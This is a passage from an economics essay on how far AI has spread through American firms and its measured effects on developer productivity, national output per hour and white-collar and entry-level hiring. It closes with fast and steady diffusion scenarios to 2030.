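If the Census series keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, half of American businesses will say they use AI by around the end of 2029. That would be remarkably fast by historical standards. But the survey counts an insurer that used a chatbot once to write an advertisement the same as one that rebuilt its claims department around AI.

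### Have firms reorganised?

Most firms that use AI make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of them apply it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of users use it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace any of those tasks.

The paper also finds that firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Workers' use of AI in more of their tasks had no significant link with job cuts once the researchers controlled for those deeper changes. Firms that already planned to shrink may have invested in AI for that purpose, so the link between deeper changes and job cuts may not be causal, but the pattern fits what happened with electric motors in factories.

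Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, they expect AI, on average, to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Even that gain in productivity would amount to less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

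Many people could easily fail to notice AI outside work. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) describes taking a few weeks off for his wedding, when he used AI only for searches and creative work such as a seating chart. He found that family, food, transport and entertainment had hardly changed. He contrasts this with the First Industrial Revolution, which brought ordinary people cheaper clothes and cookware, and the Second, which brought them sewing machines, indoor plumbing and better light. He thinks AI is in the first five years of a process that may take fifty, though he also thinks it already matters as much as electricity for office work, or soon will.

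Lambert compares four years of AI with the results of several decades of industry. Someone who took a holiday in 1773, four years after Watt's patent, would have noticed even less of the steam engine. He raises this problem himself by citing "Engels' pause", the period from 1790 to 1840 when British output per person grew quickly while workers' wages stagnated. Hardly anyone ever noticed milling machines. If AI becomes infrastructure, most of its effects will reach people as cheaper or better versions of things they already buy, and they may never attribute the change to AI.

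### What happens to a programmer's working day?

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI made developers slower. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, so the slowdown may have been very small.

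Developers had expected a speed-up, and they still believed in one afterwards. They misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

METR started a larger experiment that August with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original group now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

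METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

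This can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. The work takes 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of about a third. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026.

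People report much larger gains when asked directly. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who said that AI had made them about three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it tempting to do extra things. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week but wouldn't have been worth a week's work.

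There are good reasons to discount the answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR examined seven respondents who gave very high estimates on at least two questions, and could see the public work of two of them. Both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported the lowest gains of any group. On the other hand, the median respondent claimed they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that the tools do help.

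One of the best studies outside programming is still an older one, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. At that rate, an employer could handle the same number of problems with about 13 per cent fewer people, though customers might ask for more help once it became easier to get. But the assistant only suggested replies, so the study is a poor guide to AI agents that answer customers alone.

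### More code, fewer extra products

Saving time on a task is useful only if more work gets finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested whether AI tools have this effect, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar developers and compared the two groups before and after adoption. The effect in each row below includes the gain from earlier tools.

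| Tools in use | Increase in commits (saved batches of changes) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus interactive agents | 140% |
| Plus autonomous agents | 180% |

The 180 per cent increase in commits came with only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases, the versions that developers publish. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

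Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort, so the bottleneck equation economists use for growth applies here too. Suppose writing code is half of the work behind a release, and the other half gets no faster. Making coding 2.8 times as productive would then raise output by about 24 per cent, close to the 30 per cent they found. Even infinitely productive coding would raise output by only 26 per cent.

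This result strongly supports the normal-technology view, but the ceiling exists only while people do the other half of the work. An agent that could also test the program, talk to users and decide what to build next would raise it, and each new generation of agents takes over a little more of this work. Developers have also had less time to reorganise around autonomous agents than around autocomplete. Total app use may have stayed flat for a different reason, since people have limited time to spend on their phones.

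Even a 30 per cent rise in releases is large compared with ordinary productivity growth of about 2 per cent a year. A new tool could look more effective than it is if developers take it up just as they start a busy project, although matching them with similar developers should remove some of this bias.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, found that only 59.4 per cent of the code agents wrote survived into users' commits. The agents rewrote the rest or people threw it away. In one organisation described in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), AI-generated code went from roughly 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. A member of staff said they had no way to work out the monetary value of those lines.

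At companies that build AI, the pattern may be different. Epoch AI estimated how many hours of engineering effort each day's work represented for 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of output rose from 7.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the share with at least 24 hours' worth rose from 0.7 to 8.2 per cent. Epoch AI warns that this isn't causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same engineers would have needed without AI. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if productivity were rising faster among the most aggressive AI users than among everyone else.

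### Output per hour

The national figures show no such jump. American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is within its range over the past two years.

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the growth for that quarter alone, expressed as an annual rate. Output per hour actually grew by about 0.9 per cent in those three months, which would come to about 3.6 per cent if it continued for a year. Together with the growth figure for the whole year, this implies that growth in the previous three quarters averaged only about 1.6 per cent a year. Productivity growth often varies this much between quarters, so a single quarter is weak evidence.

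AI's contribution to productivity would be hard to detect even if every user gained a lot. If AI is involved in 1.4 per cent of all work and cuts the cost of that work by 25 per cent, it has raised productivity by about 0.35 per cent in total since it arrived. Spread over several years, that gain is much smaller than the usual quarterly changes in productivity. Unmeasured spending on reorganisation, which causes the productivity J-curve, could also hide part of the gain.

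### The people nobody hired

Employment data are more suggestive. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. The first version, in August 2025, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for anything that affected a whole firm.

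MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) stresses that firms were hiring fewer young people, not firing them, and raises a rival explanation, that many firms hired too many people after the pandemic and then stopped. Even a short hiring slowdown can have a noticeable effect. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25 and normally hires 25 new ones a year to replace those who turn 26. If it hires half as many for a single year, it ends up with about 12 per cent fewer employees in that age group, although nobody lost a job.

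The Stanford researchers partly answered this objection by showing that the decline remained when they left out technology firms, where much of the excess hiring took place. But a cautious firm may cut junior hiring first, and controlling for how the firm is doing overall wouldn't remove that effect.

Computing graduates seem to have had a particularly hard time. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports new data suggesting that some of them face a job market as tough as in a major recession. We can't tell from the severity alone whether AI or the end of the hiring boom is responsible.

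In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

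Jobs lost since April 2023 make up less than half of the gap. The rest are jobs that employers would have added if the old trend had continued, so the size of the gap depends on whether it would have continued without AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes. The timing supports these explanations for at least the early part of the decline, because white-collar employment was already falling in the summer of 2023, when fewer than 4 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI.

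AI is a more plausible cause of the recent fall in the share of job postings that are entry-level. In industries that use a lot of AI, that share was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it had barely changed. Higher interest rates alone would probably have affected junior hiring more widely.

Employers mostly say that AI has not changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok's post "So Far, So Good" discusses a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26. In it, 2.3 per cent of employers said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference. The answers were almost the same two years earlier.

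This offers only limited reassurance. An insurer that put off hiring five trainee adjusters until it saw what its new AI agent could do might well answer "no change". The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cut 5,000 jobs would cancel out one that added a single job.

Executives expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, which would remove about 1.1 million of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States. More jobs than that are already missing, so either executives are badly underestimating AI's effect or AI explains only part of the gap. The second seems more likely, given how few of them report any effect so far.

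Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that the jobs most at risk are a small share of employment, and that large sectors have often shrunk while the overall job market stayed healthy. Job losses in white-collar sectors are more unusual, because these sectors have usually added jobs.

### Two futures with the same 2026

The national data are consistent both with AI always spreading slowly and with AI being about to spread very fast. Suppose AI's share of all work doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent in the year to mid-2026. On a fast path the share keeps doubling every year, while on a steady path it keeps gaining 0.7 percentage points a year. In both cases AI cuts the cost of the work it is used for by a quarter, and the second column of each pair shows how much this adds to productivity growth that year.

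| Year to mid- | Fast path: share of work | Added growth (points) | Steady path: share of work | Added growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4% | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.2 |
| 2027 | 2.8% | 0.4 | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 5.6% | 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.2 |
| 2029 | 11.2% | 1.4 | 3.5% | 0.2 |
| 2030 | 22.4% | 2.8 | 4.2% | 0.2 |

The steady path ends close to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, and the fast path ends between their substantial and extreme scenarios. The two paths are identical up to 2026, and in 2027 their growth rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The official figure recently moved by about 2 points from one quarter to the next, so an economist who watched only output per hour might not be able to tell the paths apart until 2029.

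Surveys of how much work people do with AI should show sooner whether AI is on the fast path or the slow one, because by mid-2028 the share of work done with AI would be twice as large on the fast path. The survey question would have to stay the same, but the Census Bureau has changed its question twice in a year.
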